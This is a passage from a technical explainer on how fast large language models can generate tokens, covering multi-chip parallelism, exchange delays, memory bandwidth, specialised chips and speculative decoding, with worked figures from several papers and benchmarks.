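The one-chip row is hypothetical because the model doesn't fit on one chip. Most of the gain comes early, since eight chips are 6.5 times as fast as one, but 26 are only 1.5 times as fast as eight. Sixteen chips would reach about 219 tokens per second. Beyond 26, extra chips add more exchange time than they save in reading time, and 104 chips are barely faster than eight. The speed falls because the part of the work that can't be divided grows with the number of chips. Amdahl's law treats that part as fixed, so under it the speed would only level off.

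Two of the model's assumptions make large systems look slower than they need to be. One is that chips combine their results in a ring. They can instead use a tree, where the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of chips, and Erdil notes that a large enough system would do this. Speed would still peak at some number of chips, but it would fall more gently beyond that number.

The other assumption is that chips stop reading memory during an exchange. They could instead use the time to load the next layer's weights into their caches. A layer of this model takes up 1.75 GB, far too much for one H100's cache, but the caches of 35 chips could together hold it. If 26 chips could do all their reading during the exchanges, their limit would rise from 235 tokens per second to about 380.

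### How size, shape and bandwidth affect speed

Substituting N* into the formula gives the shortest possible time per token:

shortest time = 3 · (Lrh)^(2/3) · (pP/B)^(1/3) − 2Lrh.

For large models, the last term is small enough to ignore in rough calculations. Speed then rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth makes an answer about 26% faster, while halving the delay per hop makes it about 59% faster. On a single chip, doubling the bandwidth nearly doubles the speed, but it helps less when many chips share the work because exchanges between them take up most of the time.

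If memory became eight times as fast and the delays stayed the same, the speed would only about double. This rule no longer holds once the best number of chips falls to about one. With memory a thousand times as fast and large enough for the whole model, one chip could read all the weights in 42 microseconds, and there would be no reason to split them.

Erdil checks the cube-root rule against chips made by Groq, which keep the weights in memory on the processor itself. The chips read this memory at up to 80 TB per second, 24 times as fast as an H100, so by the rule they should generate text about 2.9 times as fast. In 2024, services using Groq's chips were generally two to three times as fast as the fastest ones on Nvidia hardware.

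The shape of a model also matters. The number of parameters grows with the number of layers and with the square of the width (the length of the list of numbers that each layer transforms), so the formula makes the shortest time proportional to

layers × width^(2/3).

Doubling the number of layers doubles both the parameters and the time per token. Making every layer 41% wider also doubles the parameters but lengthens the time per token by only about 26%.

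Developers usually increase both depth and width when they build larger models. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as it roughly did in one well-known series of dense models, speed falls with the square root of the parameter count. A model four times as large would write half as fast.

Google's PaLM models fit this rule quite well. Erdil takes their shortest times per token from a graph by Pope and colleagues: 4 milliseconds for the model with 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. Given the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Pope and colleagues also estimate an approximate square-root relationship from their data. Commercial services followed a similar pattern in 2024. Llama 3 8B ran at up to about 400 tokens per second on Nvidia chips, so the rule predicts 135 for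 a 70B model and 56 for a 405B one. Erdil reports that the fastest providers were close to both speeds.

The measurements support the cube-root rule too. Halving the bytes per weight should raise speed as much as doubling the bandwidth would, by about 26%. PaLM 540B took 36.9 milliseconds per token with two-byte weights and 28.5 with one-byte weights, a 29% gain in speed.

But the rules predict ratios better than actual times. The 28.5-millisecond result came from 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips generating 64 answers at once. At full bandwidth, these chips could have read the weights in about 7 milliseconds. Erdil also warns against relying too heavily on the agreement, because the simple model omits several effects that should slow large models further. These effects seem to cancel out in practice.

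### A more detailed model

Erdil's fuller model accounts for reading the KV cache, limited network bandwidth and mixture-of-experts designs. It also replaces the chips' advertised speeds with lower ones they can sustain, such as 75% of the H100's memory bandwidth.

By the new estimates of delay, each all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds to start, plus 1.2 for each further chip in the same server. Across several servers, each doubling of their number adds another 10 microseconds. Launching the kernel for each matrix multiplication adds 4 more. With 320 exchanges per token, the starting and launching times alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds, which would keep Llama 3 70B below 289 tokens per second even if reading the weights took no time.

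The fuller model also changes the best batch size. In the simple version, a batch of the critical size is as fast as a smaller one. When network bandwidth is limited, each answer added to the batch makes the exchanges between chips take longer, so the fastest systems use smaller batches, which raises the cost per token.

Erdil uses this model to compare three generations of Nvidia chips running Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights, producing one token per pass.

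| Chip | Maximum tokens per second | Best number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 105 | 102 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 |
| H100 | 152 | 24 |

The simple model gives about 308 tokens per second for H100s with these weights, twice the fuller model's figure. Newer chips have sped up a single answer less than their specifications suggest. The H100 reads memory about 1.65 times as fast as the A100, but the maximum token rate is only 15% higher. Over the two generations from the V100 to the H100, that maximum rose by 45%, and the number of chips needed to reach it fell by three-quarters.

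The fuller model is hardest to reconcile with market data. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million tokens. According to the model, a provider could not offer that speed at that price by producing one token per pass, even with one-byte weights. Erdil concludes that the provider probably used speculative decoding, which often yields several tokens per pass. He concedes that providers may have faster software for exchanges between chips than the model assumes.

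### Measurements within and between servers

Xu and colleagues timed a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on servers with four H100s each. They used tensor parallelism and sent one request at a time, with a 128-token prompt and a 128-token answer.

| H100s | Time to first token | Time per later token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, in one server | 150 ms | 1.17 ms | 855 |
| 4, in one server | 90 ms | 0.86 ms | 1,160 |
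| 8, in two servers | 30 ms | 11.56 ms | 87 |

Splitting the work for each token across four chips instead of two made the model write 1.36 times as fast. Adding a second server made writing more than 13 times slower, and the complete answer took 1.52 seconds instead of 0.21. Pipelines within a server gave no such gain, taking about 2 milliseconds per token with either two or four stages.

The slowdown between servers is much worse than Erdil's estimates suggest. This model needs 57 exchanges per token, so each one took around 200 microseconds when it involved both servers. Erdil's formula for an all-reduce gives about 20 microseconds for eight chips in two servers. The larger Llama-2-13B took 18 milliseconds per token on the same eight chips, which is also a little over 200 microseconds for each of its 81 exchanges.

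Delays this long probably came from that cluster's network or software settings, because other large systems are far quicker. Google's 64 chips took only 0.24 milliseconds for each of PaLM's 118 layers, including several exchanges and all the reading and arithmetic. Each of those chips is linked directly to its neighbours. The number of chips therefore matters less than how quickly they exchange small amounts of data.

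Mirzaei and Mitra tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on up to eight A100s in one server. The time per token kept falling as the number of chips rose from one to eight, even though communication grew to 30–40% of it. This agrees with Erdil's simple model, in which the best number of chips for language models of this kind is well above eight. During decode, data exchanges between chips never used more than about a quarter of the links' advertised bandwidth, because starting and coordinating them took so much of the time.

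The same study compared four ways of arranging eight chips. Tensor parallelism across all eight gave the shortest gaps between tokens, an eight-stage pipeline gave the longest, and mixtures of the two were in between. The pipeline's disadvantage shrank as larger batches filled its idle stages.

A model's designers can also reduce the number of exchanges. In a standard layer, the feedforward block waits for the output of attention. PaLM's layers compute both from the same input and add the results, which lets the chips combine some exchanges. Pope and colleagues built a version of PaLM 540B with standard layers and found that each step took 14% longer on 64 chips.

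The effect is larger in Erdil's simple model, which treats PaLM's design as halving r. That would raise the maximum speed for Llama 3 70B from 235 to about 362 tokens per second. Pope and colleagues' test probably understates the benefit for a single answer, because they used a batch of 512, where arithmetic and data transfer take up much of the time.

### Why prompts divide more easily than answers

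In Xu and colleagues' test, adding the second server cut the wait for the first token from 90 to 30 milliseconds but made decode much slower. Prefill splits across chips better than decode because all the prompt's tokens share each exchange. In a model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, reading a 1,000-token prompt takes 320 exchanges, while writing 1,000 tokens takes about 320,000. The chips also do far more arithmetic between exchanges during prefill, so the fixed delays make up a smaller share of the total time.

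Pope and colleagues timed PaLM 540B on 64 chips. The system read a 2,048-token prompt in 0.29 seconds, using 43% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. Writing 64 tokens took 1.82 seconds and used only 14% of that rate, even though the system was writing 64 answers at once. With much larger batches, usage rose to 76% of the peak rate for reading and 33% for writing.

Part of this advantage comes from a method in which each chip keeps its own intermediate results and the chips send one another the weights rather than the results. This helps only when one pass includes many tokens, because the intermediate results can then take up more space than the weights.

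Bandwidth between chips matters more during prefill than during decode. At a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number, the results for one token take up 16 KB, while those for a 2,048-token prompt take up 33 MB, well above the 10 MB at which Erdil expects bandwidth to become the main limit. Faster links can therefore shorten the wait for the first token even when they hardly affect how fast the model generates the rest.

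Extra chips still speed up prefill by less than their number. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DOPD*, write the prefill time as

C/S + τ

where C is the time that one chip would need, S is the speed-up of the arithmetic (at most the number of chips) and τ is the time for communication. Short prompts have a small C, so τ can outweigh the gain. When Liao and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model on H100s, four chips were slower than one for prompts of less than 400 tokens. With longer prompts, the four chips were at best about 2.4 times as fast. The authors recommend that operators add more copies of the model instead of splitting each copy further. That increases the number of prompts a system can handle, but it doesn't shorten the prefill of any one prompt.

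Pipelines can also work well for prefill. Since the whole prompt already exists, the first chip can start on a later part while the second processes an earlier one. Mirzaei and Mitra found that with 128 requests of 1,000 tokens each, an eight-stage pipeline delivered first tokens sooner than tensor parallelism, which spent nearly 40% of the time on communication. A single short prompt doesn't have enough work to keep all the stages busy. In Xu and colleagues' tests with one 128-token prompt, going from two stages to four increased the wait for the first token from 430 milliseconds to 1,110.

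## Chips and networks designed for fast single answers

Erdil estimates that a single answer arrives soonest on around 25 H100s, because with more chips, the exchanges between them add more time than the extra chips save. Designers can make single answers faster by using much faster memory or by shortening the synchronization delay of each exchange.

### Faster memory that holds less

Most large models keep their weights in DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The H100 uses HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is DRAM stacked beside the processor. A manufacturer can get more bandwidth by placing the DRAM directly on top of the processor, where there is room for many more connections. It can also do without DRAM and keep the weights on the processor itself in SRAM, the type of memory used for caches.

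SRAM is the fastest of these but takes up the most space. An SRAM cell is about ten times the size of a DRAM cell, according to ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by the chip company d-Matrix.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA Research, 2025) compares five designs, some of them hypothetical, in a study of how fast language models could run if software added no delays. The first three columns below come from that paper. The fourth is the smallest number of chips that could hold Llama 3 405B at one byte per weight, and the last is the time a chip would need to read its whole memory once.

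| Design | Bandwidth per chip | Capacity per chip | Chips to hold 405 GB | Time to read a full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e, as in current chips | 4 TB/s | 96 GB | 5 | 24 ms |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB | 3 | 11 ms |
| Stacked DRAM | 30 TB/s | 36 GB | 12 | 1.2 ms |
| SRAM | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB | about 790 | 0.004 ms |
| Wafer-scale SRAM | 2,250 TB/s | 11 GB | 37 | 0.005 ms |

An HBM system built for speed has far more memory than it needs. Five chips are enough to hold the model, but an operator who wants the bandwidth of 128 chips has to buy 12 TB of memory with them, about 30 times the size of the weights. SRAM systems are instead short of memory, so an operator needs hundreds of chips to run the model at all.

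The KV cache makes SRAM's limited capacity a bigger problem. Davies and colleagues calculate that a single user of Llama 3 405B with a context of 64,000 tokens needs 15.75 GB of cache, which would fill about 31 of the SRAM chips. The same cache would take up less than half of a chip with stacked DRAM.

d-Matrix has designed products of both kinds. By the company's own figures, which ServeTheHome reports, a pair of its SRAM-based Corsair cards reads about 300 TB per second but holds only about 4 GB, so Llama 3 405B would need around 100 pairs. The company's newer Raptor uses stacked DRAM and holds 32 GB per card, according to HotHardware, which mentions groups of 72 cards for very large models. Such a group would have 2.3 TB of memory. The company estimates that 64 users with contexts of a million tokens could need 935 GB for their caches alone.

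A wafer-scale chip partly overcomes SRAM's capacity problem by being very large. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of separate chips, but the company Cerebras leaves most of the wafer in one piece. Its CS-3 system has 44 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026, *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*). The SRAM can hold an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. A 70-billion-parameter model at that precision would need four wafers, and Llama 3 405B would need ten even with 8-bit weights.

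### How fast 128 chips could be

Davies and colleagues calculate speeds with a model they call LIMINAL. Its formula for the time per token is

token time = max(arithmetic time, reading time) + exposed delay.

The reading time is the size of the weights and KV caches divided by the combined bandwidth of all the chips. The exposed delay is the part that the chips can't hide behind other work, mainly

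delay per exchange × exchanges per layer × number of layers.

The paper assumes three exchanges per layer, each lasting 0.2 microseconds when fewer than 16 chips take part and 1.5 microseconds when more do. It also assumes that chips fetch upcoming weights almost perfectly and that software adds no delays, so the results are upper limits.

Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so it needs 378 exchanges per token. The speeds below are calculated for current memory, a context of 4,000 tokens and one answer at a time. The exchange times follow from the assumptions above, and almost all the remaining time is spent reading from memory.

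| Chips | Reading | Exchanges | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.6 ms | 0.08 ms | 11.6 ms | 86 |
| 32 | 2.9 ms | 0.57 ms | 3.4 ms | 290 |
| 128 | 0.72 ms | 0.57 ms | 1.3 ms | 776 |

Sixteen times as many chips generate the answer about nine times as fast. A longer context makes little difference here, because the cache is small next to 405 GB of weights. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the 128 chips would still reach 743 tokens per second. Llama 3 70B has fewer weights, so the cache matters more, and a longer context reduces the model's speed on eight chips from 486 to 378 tokens per second.

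For Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights, Erdil's fuller model gives a maximum of 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s, while LIMINAL gives about 2,100 on 128 chips. The gap comes mainly from the delay assumed for exchanges among chips, and chip bandwidth explains only a small part of it. By Erdil's estimates for H100s, an exchange among 128 chips in 16 servers would take about 55 microseconds, compared with 1.5 in LIMINAL. Even his simple model, with only 1 microsecond per hop, implies about 20 microseconds.

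LIMINAL also uses the same delay for any number of chips above 16. In its formula, adding more chips therefore always helps a little, so there is no best number. Davies and colleagues stop at 128 chips per layer because they expect exchanges among larger groups to take too long.

The 1.5 microseconds is a target for designers, well below what standard software achieves on current chips. *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall* (2026) reports tests on a server with eight H100s, mostly using four of them. Small all-reduces took at least about 23 microseconds, almost all of it spent starting and coordinating the exchange. With that delay, LIMINAL's 128 chips would generate about 106 tokens per second instead of 776.

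Better software can bring the time per exchange below 23 microseconds. In the same tests, CUDA Graphs, which replay a recorded sequence of launches, reduced the fixed delay. In the measurements of Llama-3.2-3B on four H100s, a token took 0.86 milliseconds and needed 57 exchanges, so the exchanges can't have averaged more than 15 microseconds each. That upper limit is still ten times LIMINAL's figure for a much larger group of chips.

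### Bandwidth is worth more when exchanges are short

Davies and colleagues tested the effect of faster memory by raising the bandwidth of each of the 128 chips from 4 to 120 TB per second, with the delay cut to 0.2 microseconds. Doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth gave large gains, but further increases helped less and less because the exchanges took up a growing share of the time.

The table below applies their formula to Llama 3 405B at a context of 4,000 tokens, with both delays. Speeds are in tokens per second.

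| Bandwidth per chip | 1.5 µs per exchange | 0.2 µs per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 4 TB/s | 776 | 1,250 |
| 8 TB/s | 1,080 | 2,290 |
| 16 TB/s | 1,340 | 3,910 |
| 120 TB/s | 1,690 | 10,000 |

Memory that is 30 times as fast makes the model eight times as fast when each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds, but only slightly more than twice as fast when each takes 1.5 microseconds. The case for SRAM is therefore much weaker without faster exchanges. At 1.5 microseconds, 128 stacked-DRAM chips would reach about 1,500 tokens per second, while SRAM would reach about 1,690 but need around 790 chips to hold the model.

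Those 790 chips would need to form a pipeline of at least seven groups, since LIMINAL allows only 128 to share a layer. The additional groups would add capacity without increasing speed.

The paper also varies the delay from 0.2 to 10 microseconds for a group of 128 chips and compares it with a group of eight whose delay stays at 0.2. With current memory, the larger group was faster across the whole range, even when its exchanges took 50 times as long. By the formula, the two groups would be equally fast when the larger group's delay is about 31 microseconds. That threshold falls to about 4 with stacked DRAM and about 1.25 with SRAM, although eight SRAM chips couldn't hold the model. Eight chips with fast memory already read the weights quickly, so a larger group saves less reading time, and a shorter delay is enough to cancel the saving.

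For stacked DRAM, SRAM and wafer-scale chips, Davies and colleagues expect 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second even with a context of 128,000 tokens. Both ends are close to the limits set by the exchanges. Llama 3 405B needs 378 exchanges per token, which take 0.57 milliseconds at 1.5 microseconds each. That limits the model to about 1,760 tokens per second even if reading took no time. The 70B model has 80 layers, so its limit is about 2,780.

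The range is more convincing for stacked DRAM than for SRAM. According to the same paper, SRAM-only and wafer-scale designs can't serve even the smaller models at contexts of 128,000 tokens, because the caches don't fit.

### Shortening the exchanges

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, split the time for an exchange into two parts:

exchange time ≈ rounds × delay per round + data sent / network bandwidth.

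When Llama 3.1 405B writes a single answer, each exchange carries only 32.8 KB, so the delay from its rounds matters most. A designer can reduce the delay per round or the number of rounds. In a ring of eight chips, an all-reduce takes 14 consecutive rounds. With some switches, each chip can send its partial result to the switch, which adds the results and sends back the total, so the number of rounds no longer has to grow with the number of chips.

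Software also adds to the delay. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Every Microsecond Matters* that engineers have mostly optimised these exchanges for bandwidth, even though writing long answers depends on many small exchanges. They study how close GPUs can come to the shortest delay the hardware allows, and argue that even a microsecond of overhead can affect speed and cost.

A wafer-scale chip shortens the distance between processors. Xu, Su and colleagues put the communication delay within a chip or a small group of chips at a few to tens of nanoseconds. An all-reduce takes longer than a single message, but Davies and colleagues estimate that a wafer with 25 sections could complete an all-reduce in 0.8 microseconds. That would cut the exchange time for Llama 3 405B from 0.57 to 0.30 milliseconds per token.

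The model still needs dozens of these wafers, but each layer can fit on one, which avoids slow exchanges between wafers within a layer. One layer of Llama 3 405B takes up about 3.2 GB, so each 11 GB wafer can hold three, and the token crosses to another wafer only about 40 times. LIMINAL allows 0.1 microseconds for each crossing, or 4 microseconds in all. Reading the weights would take another 0.18 milliseconds, since only one wafer reads at a time. By the formula, the system would write about 2,000 tokens per second.

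The faster a designer wants a model to produce tokens, the shorter each exchange must be. For Llama 3.1 405B, Xu, Su and colleagues assume two exchanges per layer, 10 to 25 milliseconds per token, and at most 10% of that time spent on exchanges. This leaves 1 to 2.5 milliseconds for 252 exchanges, or about 4 to 10 microseconds each.

That budget is for a system writing only 40 to 100 tokens per second. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same 10% rule would leave 0.4 microseconds per exchange. LIMINAL reaches high speeds with slower exchanges by allowing them a larger share of the time, 44% for 128 chips with current memory.

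### Fewer weights and fewer layers

In the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 reaches 52 tokens per second on eight chips and 661 on 128. The formula gives about the lower figure if the chips read all the experts for every token, although each token needs only a few. *Serving Intelligence*, a talk by Sankaralingam, one of the paper's authors, gives much higher speeds for DeepSeek-V3. Those speeds are consistent with reading only the experts each token needs.

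The talk covers several other models too. All the speeds below are calculated, and they assume current memory and one answer at a time.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Tokens/s, 8 chips | Tokens/s, 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | 402 billion | 80 | 780 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 billion | 694 billion | 522 | 2,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 43 billion | 1 trillion | does not fit | 2,600 |
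| Qwen3-235B | 21 billion | 234 billion | 863 | 1,900 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 billion | 399 billion | 1,300 | 3,800 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | 116 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 |

The revised figures overturn the paper's conclusion that no system with current memory could write 1,000 tokens per second with a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 at long contexts. They also show that total size is a poor predictor of a model's possible speed. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3 405B but could run over three times as fast.

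Extra chips speed up small models much less than large ones. Going from eight chips to 128 makes Llama 3 405B almost ten times as fast but GPT-OSS-120B only 1.6 times as fast, because eight chips already read its 5 billion active weights very quickly.

Kimi K2 is also faster than Qwen3-235B on 128 chips, even though it uses twice as many parameters per token. This is probably because it has fewer layers, 61 compared with Qwen's 94. At three exchanges per layer and 1.5 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges take 0.27 milliseconds per token for Kimi and 0.42 for Qwen. Wide models with few layers also do better in Erdil's model.

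### Measured speeds

Real systems are still well below these limits. Shan and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that runs the public benchmark InferenceX. In August 2026 they reported tests of GLM-5.1 on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. GLM-5.1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. The server used TileRT, a program designed to write one answer as fast as possible. TileRT's developers worked with SemiAnalysis on the benchmark.

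| Prompt and answer length | TileRT, 8-bit weights | Best other result, 8-bit | Best other result, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 tokens | 494 tokens/s | 136 tokens/s | 256 tokens/s |
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 340 tokens/s | 114 tokens/s | 181 tokens/s |

The 181 tokens per second came from Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a newer system that links 72 chips. TileRT was almost twice as fast on eight older chips, even though it had to read twice as many bytes per weight. The difference came from software. TileRT runs the whole writing process as a megakernel, which also handles the exchanges between chips while other work continues. It also gives the chips different jobs. In GLM-5.1's attention layers, one chip selects which earlier tokens to use, and the other seven compute attention.

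Even so, TileRT used at most about a third of the available bandwidth. Each token requires reading about 42 GB of 8-bit weights, and the eight chips can together read 64 TB per second, enough for about 1,520 tokens per second. The share would be lower if TileRT produced more than one token in some passes. Shan and colleagues attribute the low share to delays. They note that bandwidth doubles or triples with each generation of chips, but the time a chip waits for a piece of data to arrive from memory hasn't improved.

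TileRT serves only one request at a time on each server, and its developers have to prepare a new program for each model design. In August 2026 it publicly supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

NVIDIA reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user with Llama 4 Maverick on its Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. The system uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Sankaralingam calculates 1,300 tokens per second on eight chips without drafting, so the real system was slower even with drafting.

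Makers of specialised chips try to remove the same delays. Shan and colleagues describe three approaches. Groq keeps the weights in SRAM and uses a compiler to schedule every operation in advance. Cerebras spreads the computation over about 900,000 cores on one wafer. SambaNova arranges its processing units to match each model and backs them with three kinds of memory, from fast SRAM to slower but much larger DRAM. Nvidia's range now also includes Groq's technology, and OpenAI and other developers are evaluating Cerebras chips and Nvidia's Groq chips.

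Shan and colleagues write that Cerebras serves a dense 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server could, whatever software the server ran. Memory bandwidth limits the server's speed. Eight B200s could read a 70B model's 16-bit weights at most 457 times per second, or 914 times at one byte per weight, and better software can only bring a server closer to that limit.

Cerebras's advantage is less certain for mixture-of-experts models. These models read far fewer weights per token, which raises the maximum speed at which GPUs can generate tokens, but all the experts still have to fit in memory. GLM-5.1 with 8-bit weights would fill 17 Cerebras wafers, while it fits on one server with eight B200 GPUs.

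### Why 10,000 tokens per second needs new algorithms

At 10,000 tokens per second, each token takes 0.1 milliseconds. Llama 3 405B needs 378 exchanges between chips in that time, which leaves at most 0.26 microseconds for each, even if the chips spend no time reading memory. The formula gives this speed for 128 chips that each read 120 TB per second, with 0.2 microseconds per exchange, but no design in the study combines all three. Chips that fast hold only half a gigabyte each, so 128 of them could store about a sixth of the model. The study uses 0.2 microseconds only for groups of fewer than 16 chips.

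Davies and colleagues conclude that speeds of 10,000 tokens per second or more will need smaller models, shorter contexts or a way to produce tokens in parallel. Sankaralingam, who includes models that use far fewer weights, estimates that new algorithms become necessary at a higher speed, 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second.

Even the fastest of these models would struggle to reach the upper end, 100,000 tokens per second. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers and so needs 108 exchanges per token. Each exchange would have to finish in about 0.09 microseconds, slightly less than the time LIMINAL allows for sending data from one chip to the next. Faster memory wouldn't shorten the exchanges, but producing several tokens in each pass would spread them over more tokens.

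## Producing several tokens of one answer at once

When a chip is writing a single answer, a forward pass takes hardly any longer for five tokens than for one, because the chip reads the weights only once for all five. Erdil points out that the tokens also share the fixed delays of communication between chips.

A model reads its prompt many tokens at a time, but a system can write an answer this way only by guessing tokens that don't exist yet. In speculative decoding, a model that uses less compute guesses the tokens and the large model checks them. Diffusion models instead start with random tokens in many positions and improve them all together.

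### Drafting and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) of Google introduced speculative decoding in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. It works in rounds:

1. A small draft model writes g tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model processes all of them in one forward pass. This gives its own probabilities for each drafted position and for the position after the last draft.
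3. The system goes through the drafts in order and accepts each one with probability min(1, p/q). Here p is the probability that the large model gives the drafted token, and q is the probability that the draft model gave it.
4. At the first rejection, the system discards that token and everything after it. It then picks a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts every draft, it picks one extra token from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

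The system discards the later drafts because the large model evaluated them as continuations of the rejected token. Even so, every round produces at least one token, so the large model never needs more passes than in ordinary decoding. In one example from the paper, it produced a 38-token sentence in nine passes.

With the acceptance rule, each possible answer is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose only three words can come next.

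| Next word | Draft model (q) | Large model (p) | Accepted as drafted | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "cat" too often, so the system accepts it only two-thirds of the time. It rejects the other third, which is 20% of all cases, and chooses "dog" or "fox" instead with equal probability. The totals match the large model's column.

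This works for any probabilities. The system drafts and accepts a word with probability q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). Replacing rejected words adds p − min(p, q), so the word's total probability is p. A poor draft model therefore makes the system slower but doesn't make its answers worse.

### How many tokens each pass yields

Let a be the acceptance rate, the average chance that the system accepts a drafted token when it has accepted all those before it. In the table a is 0.8, the sum of the "accepted as drafted" column. If the chance is the same for every token, the system accepts at least k drafts in a row with probability aᵏ. The expected number of tokens per pass is then

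1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this gives 3.4 tokens per pass. Each token added to the draft helps less than the one before, because the system rarely accepts the later tokens of a long draft. However long the draft is, the average can't exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 5 when a = 0.8 and 10 when a = 0.9.

Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips with current memory could run Llama 3 405B at 776 tokens per second. To reach 10,000 tokens per second, each pass would have to yield about 13 tokens. That would require an acceptance rate above 0.92, even if drafting took no time and checking a long draft took no longer than checking a short one.

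Erdil uses a slightly different formula, (1 − a^g)/(1 − a), which leaves out the extra token that the checking pass supplies when the system accepts every drafted token. For the same example, this formula gives 2.95 tokens instead of 3.36.

In practice, acceptance rates vary within an answer, so a fixed draft length is sometimes too long and sometimes too short. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that a system that always used the right length could be up to about 60% faster than one with a fixed length.

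### The time spent drafting

Let c be the time for one pass of the draft model divided by the time for one pass of the large model. A round with g drafted tokens takes 1 + gc times as long as an ordinary pass, so

speed-up = (1 − a^(g+1)) / ((1 − a)(1 + gc)).

For an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a draft model that takes 5% as long as the large one, the results are:

| Drafted tokens | Tokens per pass | Speed-up |
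|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

Beyond about eight tokens, the extra drafting takes more time than it saves.

A more accurate draft model can also make the system slower. Leviathan and colleagues tested several draft models with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that translated English to German on one Google TPU v4 chip. A draft model with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made translation 3.4 times as fast. One with 800 million parameters raised the acceptance rate to 0.82, but the speed-up fell to 1.7 times because each draft took longer. The formula predicts speed-ups of 3.2 and 2.5, so it ranks the two models correctly but overestimates the speed-up from the larger one.

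Splitting the work across more chips makes drafting slower relative to a pass of the large model. On one chip, Llama 3 8B would take about 11% as long per token as Llama 3 70B, roughly in proportion to their weights. But in Erdil's simple model of many H100s, the highest speeds are 966 tokens per second for the 8B model and 234 for the 70B, so each draft token takes 24% as long as a pass of the large model. With an acceptance rate of 0.8, the best possible speed-up falls from about 2.3 to 1.7.

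Erdil's fuller model also gives a smaller gain for the 70B model than for the 405B one. It assumes 16-bit weights, Llama 3 8B as the draft model and an acceptance rate of 0.8. Speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens per second, a gain of 38%, at about the same cost per token. It raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, but the cost per token also rises by 12%. The same draft model takes up a smaller share of each round when the large model is slower.

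Erdil's text gives a 66% gain for the 70B model, but his table gives 38%. The larger figure may refer to a different point on the trade-off between speed and cost. With two drafted tokens, his formula gives 1.8 tokens per pass instead of 2.44 because it leaves out the extra token. If his calculations also leave it out, they understate the gains, especially for short drafts.

Extra chips help more when they check several alternatives for the same position than when they check longer drafts, which can't raise the limit of 1/(1 − a). *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes doing this with a draft tree, in which each branch is a possible continuation. The system follows the large model's choices through the tree until it reaches a token that the tree doesn't contain. More branches make a match more likely, but the large model has to process all of them.

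Checking drafted tokens needs spare arithmetic capacity. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that with an acceptance rate of 0.8 and five drafted tokens, the large model does 1.63 times as much arithmetic per token kept as it would without drafting. A chip writing one answer has plenty of spare capacity, but a chip with a full batch doesn't.

### Trained drafters and multi-token prediction

Developers can train a small drafter that works from the large model's own intermediate results, instead of using a separate language model. Medusa adds extra output heads that each predict a token further ahead, and EAGLE uses a small network that drafts one token after another. The 2024 survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* reports several tests with Vicuna-33B, an open chat model. Medusa made the model about 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast, EAGLE 2.1 to 2.8 times, and speculative decoding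 with a separate draft model 1.3 to 1.8 times.

A general-purpose model is sometimes a better drafter than one trained specifically for drafting. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, Kumar, Dao and May (2026) found that a general-purpose one-billion-parameter model drafted better for Llama 3.1 70B than EAGLE-3, a later version of EAGLE.

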